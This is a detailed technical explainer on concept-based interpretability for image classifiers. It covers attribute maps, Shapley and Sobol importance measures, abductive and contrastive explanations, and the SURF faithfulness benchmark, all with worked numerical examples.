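A weighted sum can differ from a coefficient found by matrix factorisation. In the earlier example, the direction for "saw blade" was (2, 0, 1) and the direction for "trees" was (0, 1, 1). For a patch with the activation (0, 3, 3), the factorisation gives coefficients of 0 and 3, so the patch contains only trees. But the weighted sum of the activation along the saw-blade direction is 0 + 0 + 3 = 3, because both directions use the third channel. A map based on this sum would show some saw blade among the trees.

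Scaling each map to its own maximum can also mislead, because the map for a photograph whose highest coefficient is 0.2 then looks as bright as the map for one whose highest coefficient is 3. De Santis and colleagues instead use a fixed scale, on which 1 is a typical high value for the example images and 0 is a typical high value for the random ones. On this scale, a map can stay dark when the attribute is absent.

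### Tracing a coefficient back to the pixels

CRAFT averages the activations over the grid before it factorises them, so a new photograph gets a single coefficient for each attribute and no map. To locate an attribute, Fel and colleagues ask which pixels its coefficient depends on. If $x$ is the photograph, $a$ its activation and $u$ the coefficients, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial x} = \frac{\partial u}{\partial a}\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial x}$$

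Ordinary backpropagation computes the last factor. The other factor is harder to compute because no fixed formula gives $u$. Instead, an algorithm searches for the non-negative coefficients that best fit the activation.

Fel and colleagues use implicit differentiation, which needs only the conditions that the best coefficients satisfy. The error must not fall when an attribute's positive coefficient changes slightly in either direction, or when a zero coefficient is raised. These conditions must hold again after a small change in the activation, which determines how far the coefficients move, so the program doesn't have to retrace the steps of the search.

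For example, the activation (4, 3, 5) has coefficients of 2 for "saw blade" and 3 for "trees". If the second channel rises from 3 to 3.9, the best coefficients become 1.9 and 3.5. The saw-blade direction doesn't use the second channel, but the larger "trees" coefficient accounts for more of the third channel and leaves less for "saw blade". A pixel that raises the second channel therefore counts slightly against "saw blade".

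With the activation (0, 3, 2), the best non-negative coefficients are 0 and 2.5. Without the constraint, the saw blade's coefficient would be −0.11 and would change with every small change in the activation. The constraint keeps it at 0, so a gradient map for "saw blade" is correctly blank.

Once the derivative is available, any gradient-based heatmap method can target an attribute instead of a class. Fel and colleagues used Grad-CAM in their examples. Methods such as RISE don't need the derivative. They mask parts of the photograph, recompute the coefficients and record how the chosen attribute's coefficient changes.

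Fel and colleagues call the results "concept attribution maps", but the maps explain the attribute's coefficient, not the logit. A bright area on the map for "ski pants" influenced how much of that attribute the network detected. That area could be snow beside the trousers, if snow raises the coefficient. CRAFT measures the effect on the output separately, with one non-negative number for the whole attribute. This number shows how strongly "ski pants" influences the output for "shovel", but not whether it raises or lowers it.

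### Splitting the evidence by attribute

A contribution map has to trace an attribute's effect from the image to the logit. Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), an older attribution method, starts with the logit and passes its value back through the network as relevance. Each unit divides the relevance it receives among the units that feed it, in proportion to their contributions. Concept Relevance Propagation, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2023, keeps the relevance of only selected units at a chosen layer, such as those in one channel, and continues the backward pass from these alone.

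Suppose a logit of 3 consists of +4 from a channel for stripes and −1 from a channel for grass. Three quarters of the activation for stripes comes from the left half of the picture and one quarter from the right. All of the activation for grass comes from the right half.

| Channels that keep their relevance | Left half | Right half | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Stripes | 3 | 1 | 4 |
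| Grass | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The right half of the image contains evidence for the class and equally strong evidence against it. The restricted maps show both, but the ordinary map, in the top row, leaves that half blank.

The names "stripes" and "grass" come from the example, not the method, which follows a channel without establishing what the channel represents. Kuroki and Yamasaki point out this weakness. If the channel responds to several unrelated things, its map combines them.

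### Integrated Gradients for an attribute

Visual-TCAV starts from an attribute that the user has defined with example images. To measure its contribution, De Santis and colleagues apply Integrated Gradients to a layer's activations instead of the pixels. The path runs in 300 steps from a grid of zeros to the actual activations, and gives each channel an attribution at each position. They weight the channels by how strongly they correlate with the attribute, multiply the result by the presence map and add up the grid:

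$$\text{contribution} = \sum_{\text{positions } i} M_i \sum_k p_k\,\mathrm{IG}_{k,i}$$

Here $p_k$ and $M_i$ are scaled between 0 and 1. In one example, a network trained on ImageNet mistook an ox for a dalmatian, and "spotted" accounted for more than half of the dalmatian logit. We can't add these shares, because two attributes may use the same channels in the same place.

For networks with more than two classes, the method sets negative attributions to zero before summing. In the four-patch example, −1.5 and −0.5 would become 0, so yellow would seem irrelevant to a class it counts against. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and plan to include negative contributions.

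They tested the method on networks when they already knew roughly what each one relied on, much as Kim and colleagues had done with captions. The photographs showed zebras, taxis and cucumbers, and some had a tag, a coloured square with the letter Z, T or C, at a random position. They trained five networks, with the correct tag on 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the training photographs respectively. They then gave each network 200 photographs per class with the wrong tag, which a network that relied on the tags should misclassify.

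Accuracy fell as the share of tagged training photographs rose, and the measured contributions of objects and tags mostly changed to match. The TCAV scores for the objects were nearly the same for the first four networks, although the objects' importance varied a lot between them. This supports using magnitudes instead of signs alone.

The network trained only on tagged photographs labelled every picture without a T or a C as a zebra, whether or not there was a Z. Visual-TCAV correctly gave the Z tag a contribution of almost zero. The actual evidence was the absence of the other two tags, which no map of present attributes can show because an absence has no location. Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients highlighted the whole picture.

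### Finding regions from a text

CE-FAM replaces the example images with a text such as "blue feather". Kuroki and Yamasaki add a small branch to the classifier and train it to turn the classifier's activations for a photograph into the list of numbers that CLIP produces for the same photograph. The attribute's score is the similarity between the branch's output and CLIP's numbers for the text. The gradients of this score are the channel weights in Grad-CAM's formula.

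This produces one map for each layer of the classifier. To choose between them, Kuroki and Yamasaki mask each layer's most relevant channels one by one and see how far the attribute's score falls. They use the map from the layer where masking has the largest effect. To measure the contribution, they mask the channels in the same way but record the class probability instead of the attribute's score.

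They compared the maps with outlines from Broden using normalised region accuracy, which is 0 for a random region and 1 for a perfect one. A map counts as a hit if it scores above 0.5. CLIP-Dissect and WWW, the other methods in the table, use CLIP to match attributes to single channels.

| | ResNet-50, region accuracy | ResNet-50, hits | ViT-B/16, region accuracy | ViT-B/16, hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
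| CLIP-Dissect | 0.220 | 10.5% | 0.105 | 1.3% |
| WWW | 0.180 | 4.8% | 0.232 | 1.7% |
| CE-FAM | 0.239 | 14.9% | 0.273 | 19.3% |

CE-FAM has the best results in every column. Its lead in hits is more informative than its lead in region accuracy, because the other methods leave out attributes they can't match to a channel, so their region accuracy is an average over easier cases. But even CE-FAM found the right region in fewer than one case in five. It also did worse than CLIP-Dissect on colours, scoring 0.294 against 0.393 when the researchers allowed each method four candidate maps and kept the best. This may be because a single channel is often enough to detect a colour.

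The maps depend on the new branch as well as the classifier. They show which activations the branch uses to imitate CLIP, and the classifier may use the same activations for something else. Each attribute's contribution is a single number, so it doesn't show whether yellow counts equally in every bright patch. Masking the channels for "yellow" may also remove other attributes that share them. Kuroki and Yamasaki had no correct contributions to compare theirs with and checked them only on examples.

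### ConEx and its two measures

*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) also automates the collection of example images. A language model lists visual attributes for each class, and GroundedSAM, which combines Grounding DINO with the Segment Anything Model, searches photographs for them. ConEx keeps attributes that occur in at least 15% of a class's photographs and pass a test of how well the regions cover the object. This left 3,602 attributes for ImageNet. ConEx then computes each CAV from 100 segments that show the attribute and 100 that show other attributes.

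ConEx's presence map is similar to Visual-TCAV's. For the contribution map, ConEx multiplies the presence $M_i$ at each position by the LRP relevance $R_i$ of the attribute's channels there. This suppresses regions where only one of the two is high, but it counts presence twice, because the relevance already depends on how active the channels are. In the example with four patches, the relevance is −1.5, −0.5, 0 and 0. If a coefficient of 3 corresponds to full presence, the products are −1.5, −0.17, 0 and 0. Patch 1 now seems nine times as important as patch 2 instead of three times, and the values no longer add up to −2.

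ConEx combines the attributes in one heatmap by weighting each attribute's map by the relative drop in the class probability when that attribute's region is blacked out. If the probability rises instead, the weight is negative and reverses the signs in the map. For example, if blacking out the yellow region raised the probability from 0.5 to 0.6, the weight would be −0.2, and patch 1 would get −0.2 × −1.5 = +0.3, which looks like evidence for the class. This may be rare in practice, since ConEx chooses attributes typical of the class.

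Elisha and colleagues propose two measures of attribute quality. Vector-Concept Match (VCM) is the average cosine similarity between an attribute's vector and the activations of new segments that show the attribute. Concept-Class Match (CCM) is the average cosine similarity between that vector and the gradient of the class logit. The table shows CCM multiplied by 100.

| | VCM, ResNet-50 | CCM, ResNet-50 | VCM, ViT-B | CCM, ViT-B |
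|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 0.53 | 23.0 | 0.38 | 12.3 |
| ICE | 0.49 | 21.4 | 0.34 | 10.2 |
| MCD | 0.56 | 20.2 | 0.42 | 11.5 |
| ConEx | 0.68 | 28.0 | 0.53 | 18.4 |

ConEx scores highest on both VCM and CCM. Its use of segments helps with VCM, since the average over three convolutional networks fell from 0.68 to 0.59 when the CAVs came from whole photographs. But VCM doesn't test whether the similarity is lower for segments that lack the attribute, so a vector that resembles every activation could also score well. CCM is higher when attributes support the class, so an attribute that correctly counts against it, such as yellow for "indigo bunting", would lower the score.

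ConEx did slightly but consistently better than other methods on tests of faithfulness. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it had an insertion score of 59.1 and a deletion score of 8.5, compared with 58.0 and 9.5 for the next best method and 54.8 and 12.7 for Grad-CAM. ConEx has some advantage here because its weights come from blacking out regions and measuring the drop in probability, which is close to what the deletion score measures.

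FunnyBirds is a more independent test. It consists of computer-generated birds whose beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail can be removed one at a time without leaving a grey patch. For each bird, the test compares a map's ranking of the parts with how much the logit changes when each part is removed. ConEx had the highest correctness score of the six methods, 0.64, and the next highest was 0.61. But the score is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\rho$, where $\rho$ is the average rank correlation, so 0.64 corresponds to a correlation of only 0.28, which means that even ConEx often put the parts in the wrong order.

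### How much of the image does a patch represent?

All these maps assume that the activation at a position describes that part of the photograph. This is only roughly true.

The layer's grid limits how much detail a map can show. ResNet-50's last grid has 7 by 7 cells for a standard photograph, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels. A bird's beak may fill a small part of one cell or extend across two, and smoothing the map can't recover its outline. De Santis and colleagues found that maps from earlier layers, which have finer grids, were more detailed. But those layers recognised the attribute "car" poorly, so using a finer grid can make an attribute harder to detect.

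An activation also depends on pixels outside its own cell. The region that can affect it, its receptive field, grows with every layer. In VGG-16, a cell of the last grid covers 16 by 16 pixels, but its receptive field is 196 by 196 pixels, about 150 times the area. For a cell near the centre, the field covers 77% of the photograph. Pixels near the edge of the field usually have much less influence than those in the middle, but a high coefficient for "jeans" in one cell may still be partly due to the boots below it.

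In a vision transformer, attention can move information between any two patches. Suppose a patch showing snow has a snow coefficient of 5, and a patch showing a dog has a snow coefficient of 0. If attention replaces the dog patch's activation with a mix of 60% its own activation and 40% the snow patch's, the dog patch's snow coefficient becomes 2. A presence map then shows snow on the dog. If the classifier uses this activation, a contribution map also assigns the snow's influence to the dog's position.

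Brocki and Chung (2023), in *Class-Discriminative Attention Maps for Vision Transformers*, compared maps from the end of a transformer with changes at its start. Their method multiplies each activation entering the last attention layer by the gradient of a class logit and adds up the products for each patch. Instead of a class logit, the target can be the similarity to the average of some example images, such as 30 photographs of zebras. The maps are signed, so a patch can count for or against the target. In one photograph, parts of an elephant's trunk counted against "African elephant" and for "zebra", perhaps because the wrinkles resemble stripes.

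As a check, they removed one patch at a time before the first layer, when each patch still contained only information from its own pixels, and measured the change in the output. These changes had a correlation of 0.44 with their maps, 0.34 with an earlier method that combines attention with gradients, and 0.10 with raw attention. The signs largely agreed. Removing single patches is an imperfect test because two patches can show the same thing and substitute for each other. Still, a correlation of 0.44 is low enough that much of the information could have entered the network at one position and influenced the output from another.

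Elisha and colleagues consider the problem unsolved and draw no maps for vision transformers. They still compute CAVs for these models by averaging the activations of the patches that overlap a segment. In the 12-layer ViT-B, VCM was 0.49 at the first layer, 0.54 at the sixth and 0.40 at the last. We would expect the fall at the end if patches gradually took on information from elsewhere in the image, but the later layers may instead represent the attributes differently.

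A transformer's patches still retain some information about position. When Kuroki and Yamasaki arranged them back into a grid, CE-FAM's maps of whole objects were hits in 78% of cases, slightly more than the 74% for ResNet-50. A transformer's map may therefore be good enough to locate a dog but unreliable for locating its collar.

### Why overlap with an outline is not enough

Comparing a presence map with a human-drawn outline is a reasonable test of it. If the map for an attribute named "hair" is brightest on the sky, either the name or the map is wrong. But high overlap doesn't show that the map describes the classifier. A segmentation model's outline of the hair would score almost perfectly without running the classifier. This matters for methods that take their regions or names from another model, as HU-MCD does with SAM.

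Overlap is even weaker evidence for contribution maps. Suppose people outline patches 1 and 2 in the first example as yellow. The map would overlap this outline perfectly whether the class weight was −0.5, +2 or so close to zero that yellow made no practical difference.

Low overlap doesn't prove a map is bad either, since a classifier may recognise cars by the road beneath them. Kuroki and Yamasaki also measure how much of a map's brightness falls on the object, and note that people consider a high value desirable because it suggests the model relies on the object. But relying on the object would be a merit of the classifier rather than the map.

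ConEx also had the best overlap with ImageNet objects, scoring 0.76 on ResNet-50, compared with 0.75 for the next method and 0.58 for Grad-CAM. Elisha and colleagues acknowledge that this measures spatial precision and doesn't guarantee a better explanation. We could test both kinds of map by recolouring the yellow feathers in a photograph and leaving the rest unchanged. The coefficient for yellow should fall in those patches, and the logit should change in the direction the contribution map predicts, by roughly the predicted amount.

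## How much does each attribute contribute, and do the attributes account for the output?

Suppose a network computes a logit of 1 for "zebra" if it detects stripes or a mane, and 0 if it detects neither. A photograph shows both. Several reasonable definitions of the importance of stripes give different numbers even in this simple case.

### Removal, Shapley values and Sobol indices

The simplest definition of an attribute's importance is the drop in the output when we set its coefficient to zero and leave the others alone. If we remove the stripes, the mane still produces a logit of 1, so the drop is 0. The drop is also 0 if we remove only the mane, because the stripes produce the same logit. Both attributes then have an importance of 0, although removing them together would lower the logit from 1 to 0.

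The Shapley value, the rule from economics on which SHAP is based, adds the attributes one at a time and averages each one's effect over all possible orders. If stripes come first, they raise the logit from 0 to 1. If they come second, they change nothing. Their importance is the average, 1/2. For $m$ attributes the formula is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(m-|S|-1)!}{m!}\,\big(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big)$$

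where $v(S)$ is the output when only the attributes in the set $S$ are present.

CRAFT uses a third definition, the total Sobol index. Fel and colleagues multiply each coefficient by its own random number between 0 and 1, called a mask, rebuild the activation and run the rest of the network. They repeat this with many masks and compute

$$S_i^T=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid \text{all masks except } M_i)\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

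Here $Y$ is the output and $M_i$ is the mask of attribute $i$. The numerator measures how much $Y$ varies, on average, when only $M_i$ changes.

The arithmetic is easiest if each mask is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In the zebra example, the logit is then 1 in three of the four combinations, so its variance is 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/16. If the mane is on, the stripes don't change the logit, so the variance is 0. If the mane is off, the logit is 1 or 0 with equal probability, so the variance is 1/4. The average of these two variances is 1/8, so the index for stripes is 1/8 divided by 3/16, or 2/3.

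Now suppose the network needs both stripes and a mane. Removing either one lowers the logit to 0, so each has a removal importance of 1. The other two measures don't change.

| Importance of each attribute | Either one is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Total Sobol index | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Removing an attribute tests whether this prediction would hold without it. Shapley values divide the change in the output among the attributes, so they always add up to that change. The Sobol indices in the table add up to 4/3 because variation that depends on both attributes is counted once for each.

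Sobol indices also exaggerate differences in effect size. Suppose stripes add 3 to a logit and grass subtracts 1, and neither affects the other's contribution. Removal and the Shapley value both give 3 and −1. Variance grows with the square of an effect, so the Sobol indices are 0.9 and 0.1. Grass seems to matter one ninth as much as stripes instead of one third, and the indices don't show that it lowers the logit.

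Fel and colleagues chose the Sobol measure over the TCAV score, which relies on gradients, because gradients are noisy in large networks, and more so in layers further from the output. They ranked CRAFT's attributes by each measure, then removed or restored the attributes' coefficients in order of importance. On more than 100,000 images, the logit fell faster with the Sobol ranking as they removed coefficients, and rose faster as they restored them. The same was true for attributes from PCA and two other factorisations.

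This is good evidence that Sobol indices predict the effect of removing attributes better than TCAV scores do. But the test favours Sobol indices, because setting a coefficient to zero is an extreme case of the masking used to compute them. TCAV was unlikely to do well, because it measures the effect of a tiny change and counts only its sign.

### Completeness and ConceptSHAP

*On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) applies the Shapley value to a whole dataset. Its method, ConceptSHAP, replaces the output $v(S)$ with a completeness score, which measures how well the attributes in $S$ are enough to recover the class. A small network learns to turn the attributes' scores back into an activation, and the rest of the original network classifies the result. If this gives an accuracy of $a$, the original network's accuracy is $a_0$ and random guessing would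 achieve $a_r$, the completeness score is

$$\eta=\frac{a-a_r}{a_0-a_r}$$

Suppose the original accuracy is 0.9, guessing gives 0.1, and we can reach 0.5 with stripes alone, 0.5 with the mane alone and 0.7 with both. The completeness scores are then 0.5, 0.5 and 0.75. Each attribute adds 0.5 if it comes first and 0.25 if it comes second, so each has an importance of 0.375, the average of the two. To get importances for a single class, ConceptSHAP computes the completeness score from that class's photographs only.

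*Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) suggests computing the score for the named attributes in a TCAV study and labelling more attributes if it is too low.

A high score doesn't show that the network uses the attributes, however. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) proves this indirectly for the simplest case, one attribute $c$ that is present (+1) or absent (−1) and a network with two possible outputs $h$, also coded as +1 and −1. Before the adjustment for guessing, the completeness score equals

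$$\frac12+\frac12\sum_{\ell=\pm1}\Pr(c=\ell)\,\big|\mathbb{E}[h\mid c=\ell]\big|$$

Suppose half of the photographs show stripes, and the network labels 90% of these "zebra" and 20% of the others. The two averages are 0.8 and −0.6, so the score is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.4 + 0.3) = 0.85. This is how often we would guess the network's label correctly if we knew only whether the photograph showed stripes. If grass appeared in exactly the same photographs as stripes, it would get the same score, even if it had no effect on the network's output.

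ConceptSHAP also takes a lot of computation. Computing the score requires training the small network first, and the number of sets doubles with each additional attribute. Five attributes have 32 sets, but 25 have more than 33 million, so in practice researchers estimate the values from a sample of sets.

### Sets of attributes instead of scores

The Shapley value and the Sobol index don't distinguish a network that needs either of two attributes from one that needs both. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by listing sets of attributes instead of scoring each attribute.

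A sufficient set, also called an abductive explanation, is a minimal set of attributes that preserves the prediction when we erase all the others. A contrastive set is a minimal set whose erasure changes the prediction. A set is minimal if no smaller part of it would have the same effect. If either stripes or a mane alone is enough for the network to predict "zebra", there are two sufficient sets, {stripes} and {mane}, and one contrastive set, {stripes, mane}. If the network needs both, the only sufficient set is {stripes, mane}, and the contrastive sets are {stripes} and {mane}.

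Canizales and colleagues defined 150 to 300 attributes by text. They used CLIP to turn captions for each attribute into a direction, and a linear map to translate between CLIP's activations and the classifier's. They tested CLIP itself, ResNet-18 and VGG19 on everyday photographs and satellite images, with up to three methods of erasing an attribute. One method makes the smallest change to the activation that removes its similarity to the erased attributes and keeps its similarity to the others.

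The lists can be very long. One version of the search found an average of 548 sufficient sets and 1,602 contrastive sets per photograph for cars that a ResNet-18 classified correctly. It found more than 10,000 sufficient sets per image for satellite images of lakes that a VGG19 mistook for pasture.

Canizales and colleagues therefore looked for a few sets that apply to many images. In each of four groups of images, such as the correctly classified cars, five or fewer sets covered every image under at least one erasure method. This makes the explanation short enough to read, but such coverage is unsurprising when each image has hundreds of valid sets. When a group was split at random, the most frequent sets in the two halves mostly overlapped, which is better evidence than the coverage.

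Some of the common sets made little sense. For CLIP, "fairy" and "coal" were each among the most widely applicable explanations for images of annual crops. "Smoke, rat and duck" was among those for images of lakes or sea that CLIP labelled as forest. Canizales and colleagues interpret such cases as signs that a model relies on irrelevant attributes. The direction for "fairy" may also represent something else in satellite images, such as a colour. Canizales and colleagues acknowledge that differences between models may be due to the linear maps.

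A set of attributes is sufficient if it preserves the prediction whichever of the other attributes we erase. With 300 attributes and a set of 10, there are $2^{290}$ combinations to check. Canizales and colleagues check only the one in which all the others are erased, so their claim that a set is sufficient also depends on the assumption that restoring an attribute never changes the prediction away from the original class.

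To test this assumption, they restored up to ten random attributes, one at a time. The original prediction stayed the same in 52.5% to 99.1% of cases, depending on the model and the group of images. They conclude that the property holds for the great majority of combinations, but at the lower end it failed almost half the time. For example, a set of attributes can be sufficient for "annual crop" while the river is missing, but evidence for the river can outweigh that set once it is restored.

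Contrastive sets are safer because a single successful erasure shows that the prediction can change. Canizales and colleagues prove that their definition doesn't need the assumption. In practice, a search that shrinks a set by one attribute at a time can still miss a smaller set inside it, but erasing the set it returns does change the prediction.

### Why deletion is an unreliable test

All of these sets depend on how we erase an attribute. One of the three methods rewrites the activation as a sum of a few attributes. With this method, VGG19's prediction often changed even when nothing had been erased, so Canizales and colleagues dropped it for VGG19.

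The same difficulty affects the deletion tests that researchers use to compare methods of discovering attributes. To delete an attribute, ACE covers its pixels with grey, MCD fills them in from their surroundings, HU-MCD masks them inside the network, and CRAFT sets coefficients to zero. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, point out that nearly every new method came with its own test and that nobody had compared the tests. They argue that deletion is unreliable for two reasons.

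One problem is that it's unclear what deleting an attribute means. Setting its coefficient to zero should remove that attribute and leave the others intact, but nothing guarantees this. In the example of the saw blade and the trees, the activation was (4, 3, 5). If the directions are (2, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), deleting the first attribute leaves (0, 3, 3). If they are (2, 1, 2) and (0, 1, 1), which fit the activation equally well, it leaves (0, 1, 1), so the deletion also removes two thirds of the trees' contribution.

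The other reason, which also applies to pixel deletion, is that the edited image or activation may be unlike anything the network normally receives, so a large drop in the output does not necessarily mean that the attribute mattered. Kumar and Ahuja cite earlier work in which researchers altered a model to behave differently on unrealistic inputs, which hid its reliance on an undesirable feature from explanation methods that use such inputs.

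This second objection is strong when we delete pixels, because the damaged picture passes through the whole network, but much weaker when we delete a coefficient just before the final linear layer. Subtracting $z_kd_k$ from the activation there changes a class's logit by exactly $-z_k\,w^{\mathsf T}d_k$, where $w$ is the class's weight vector, whether or not the remaining activation is realistic. Removal and the Shapley value also agree at that layer, because each attribute's contribution to the logit does not depend on the others.

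### Computing the logits from the explanation

Kumar and Ahuja propose a test called Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), which uses a simple rule, called a surrogate, to estimate the model's output from the explanation alone. If the estimate is close to the model's output, the attributes and their importances account for that output. The test does not require deleting anything.

They require the surrogate to be simple, because it represents the calculation a reader has to do to get from the explanation to the prediction. They also require it to use every part of the explanation, including the importances, and they require the test to compare the outputs for all classes, not just the predicted one.

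The exact explanation of a final linear layer suggests what the surrogate should look like. If $h$ is the activation and $f_i$ the vector of weights for class $i$, the logit, apart from a constant, is

$$y_i=h^{\mathsf T}f_i=\|f_i\|\;h^{\mathsf T}\frac{f_i}{\|f_i\|}$$

This is the score of one attribute, the direction $f_i/\|f_i\|$, multiplied by an importance of $\|f_i\|$. SURF applies the same rule to the $K$ attributes that a method has found for the class:

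$$\hat y_i=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_{i,k}\,z_{i,k}$$

Here $z_{i,k}$ is the coefficient of attribute $k$ and $\alpha_{i,k}$ is its importance for class $i$. If "saw blade" has a coefficient of 2 and an importance of 1.5, and "trees" has a coefficient of 3 and an importance of −0.5, the surrogate's logit for "chain saw" is 2 × 1.5 − 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. The surrogate has no parameters to train.

SURF then measures two errors, averaged over the test images. The logit error is the mean absolute difference between $y_i$ and $\hat y_i$ over all classes. The probability error compares the probabilities after softmax:

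$$\frac12\sum_i|p_i-\hat p_i|$$

The error ranges from 0, when the two sets of probabilities are identical, to 1, when they don't overlap. Suppose the network assigns probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to three classes, and the surrogate assigns 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25. The probabilities differ by 0.3, 0.15 and 0.15, and the error is half the sum of these differences, or 0.3, even though both models favour the same class.

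The two errors complement each other. Typical logit sizes vary between networks, so a logit error of 2 is hard to judge by itself. The logit error is also averaged over all classes, which gives little weight to the predicted one. Probabilities have a fixed scale, but softmax emphasises the top class, so a surrogate can have a low probability error even when its logits for most other classes are wrong.

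### Random explanations as a check

Kumar and Ahuja tested SURF on explanations whose faithfulness they already knew. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on Caltech-101, a collection of photographs of about 100 kinds of object. The first explanation was exact because it used the final layer's own weights, with one attribute per class. For the second, they replaced the importances with random numbers between 0 and 1, and for the third, they replaced the directions with random ones too. A good measure should give the exact explanation a perfect score and each later explanation a worse one.

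They compared SURF with two earlier measures that also use surrogates. ICE's measure rebuilds the activation from the coefficients and passes it through the original final layer. ConceptSHAP's measure trains a network with about a million parameters to rebuild the activation. The first three rows of the table show how often the surrogate's top class matched the network's.

| | Exact explanation | Random importances | Random importances and directions |
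|---|---|---|---|
| ICE's measure | 100% | 100% | 3.3% |
| ConceptSHAP's measure | 9.02% | 9.02% | 97.6% |
| SURF's surrogate | 100% | 97.5% | 1.3% |
| SURF's probability error | 0.000 | 0.862 | 0.883 |

Random importances got a perfect score on ICE's measure because the measure doesn't use importances. It can show whether the attributes preserve the information in the activation, but not whether they are ranked correctly.

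The results for ConceptSHAP's measure are stranger, since the exact explanation scored 9.02% and the random one scored 97.6%. A network of that size should be able to reproduce the logits from the exact attributes, so its training probably failed. That is still a problem for the measure, because a researcher who saw only the low score would blame the explanation. The random explanation's high score shows that a trained surrogate can also make meaningless attributes look faithful, much as a concept bottleneck can classify accurately with random directions.

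SURF's probability error rises at each step, but mostly at the first. This may be due to the size of the random importances as well as their randomness. If they are much smaller than the true ones, the surrogate's logits are all close to zero and softmax gives every class a similar probability. The top class was still right 97.5% of the time, while the logit of the correct class was off by 83% on average, which is consistent with this explanation.

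### The benchmark

Kumar and Ahuja then tested seven methods on the same ResNet-50, with five attributes per class. One of them, CDISCO, finds directions with a technique closely related to PCA and uses gradients to measure their importance. For ConceptSHAP, they found 100 directions for all classes together and kept the five most important for each class. Rank correlation measures how closely the surrogate's ranking of all the classes matches the network's.

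| | Same top class | Probability error | Logit error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 99.2% | 0.195 | 1.04 | 0.366 |
| HU-MCD | 99.7% | 0.384 | 1.97 | 0.149 |
| MCD | 99.4% | 0.426 | 2.60 | 0.145 |
| ICE | 98.9% | 0.628 | 3.33 | 0.093 |
| CRAFT | 90.6% | 0.878 | 3.19 | 0.068 |
| ConceptSHAP | 6.3% | 0.882 | 3.28 | 0.005 |
| CDISCO | 0.2% | 0.932 | 3.40 | 0.002 |

Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful to the network. Even the SAE, which did best, has errors that matter. An error of 0.195 means that about a fifth of the total probability goes to the wrong classes.

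Five of the seven methods agreed with the network's top class more than 90% of the time, but that agreement alone doesn't show that they are faithful. The clearest example is CRAFT, which usually matched the network's top class but had a probability error almost as high as that of a completely random explanation.

According to Kumar and Ahuja, one reason is that most methods find a class's attributes only in photographs of that class. To compute all the logits for a photograph of a chain saw, SURF also has to apply the attributes found for pianos and dolphins, which were not meant to describe chain saws. ConceptSHAP and the SAE avoid this problem because they share attributes across classes, but ConceptSHAP still did badly.

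MCD and HU-MCD also have an advantage over methods that use single directions, because each of their five attributes is a subspace that may contain several directions. Kumar and Ahuja computed each direction's importance directly from the final layer's weights, so the explanation contains more numbers than five coefficients and five importances.

The ranking of the methods partly depends on the network. On InceptionV3, the probability error was 0.226 for the SAE and 0.327 for MCD. On VGG11, a smaller relative of VGG-16, the SAE's error was 0.567, not far below ICE's 0.616, but its top class matched the network's only 62.4% of the time, compared with 93.7% for ICE. For a vision transformer that estimates people's ages, the SAE was off by 3.67 years on average, which is large given that the model's own average error was 5.14 years.

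As the number of attributes grew, only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily before levelling off. The SAE improved at first and then fluctuated. The results for CDISCO, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP and ICE improved only slightly or got worse on at least one of the two errors. HU-MCD was more faithful than MCD with few attributes but less faithful with many, which qualifies the advantage it had shown in its own deletion test.

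### Did the methods claim that importances add up?

SURF multiplies each coefficient by its importance and adds the products. This is a fair test of an explanation meant to account for a logit, but some importances aren't designed for this calculation. CRAFT's importances, for example, are Sobol indices, which are shares of variance. In the earlier example, stripes contributed 3 to the logit and grass contributed −1, for a total of 2, while their Sobol indices were 0.9 and 0.1. If both coefficients are 1, SURF's surrogate gives a logit of 1 instead of 2, even though the attributes and their indices are correct.

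CRAFT's large probability error may largely reflect this difference in scale. If the network gives its top class a probability of 0.9 and the surrogate gives each of 100 classes a probability of 0.01, the error is 0.89, close to CRAFT's 0.878. Multiplying all of CRAFT's importances by one fitted constant would show how much of the error comes from scale. Scale is not the whole problem, because CRAFT's rank correlation was only 0.068, and rank correlation doesn't depend on a common scale.

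The missing sign probably also explains why CRAFT's surrogate did much worse than guessing on photographs of celebrities. A network predicted whether each of a list of attributes, such as eyeglasses, was present, and the surrogate was right only 19.6% of the time. CRAFT's coefficients and importances are never negative, so their products can't add up to a negative logit, which would mean "absent". Most of these attributes are absent from most faces, so a surrogate that nearly always predicts "present" would have about this accuracy. The result shows that we can't calculate the prediction from CRAFT's numbers, though CRAFT may still have ranked the attributes correctly.

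Kumar and Ahuja argue for an additive rule on the grounds that readers should be able to work out the output from the explanation alone. Attribute importances often don't add up to the output, though readers who see them listed may well assume they do. A method that claims only to rank a class's attributes needs a different test, such as whether changing higher-ranked attributes in photographs of that class changes the logit more than changing lower-ranked ones.

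SURF also covers only the final layer. The part of the network after an earlier layer is non-linear, so even a correct explanation may not fit an additive rule. For example, if either stripes or a mane is enough for a logit of 1, no fixed pair of importances gives 1 for stripes alone, 1 for a mane alone and 1 for both. Kumar and Ahuja leave a version for earlier layers to future work. This is a considerable gap, because the final layer of most classifiers is already a weighted sum, and much of what people want explained happens before it.

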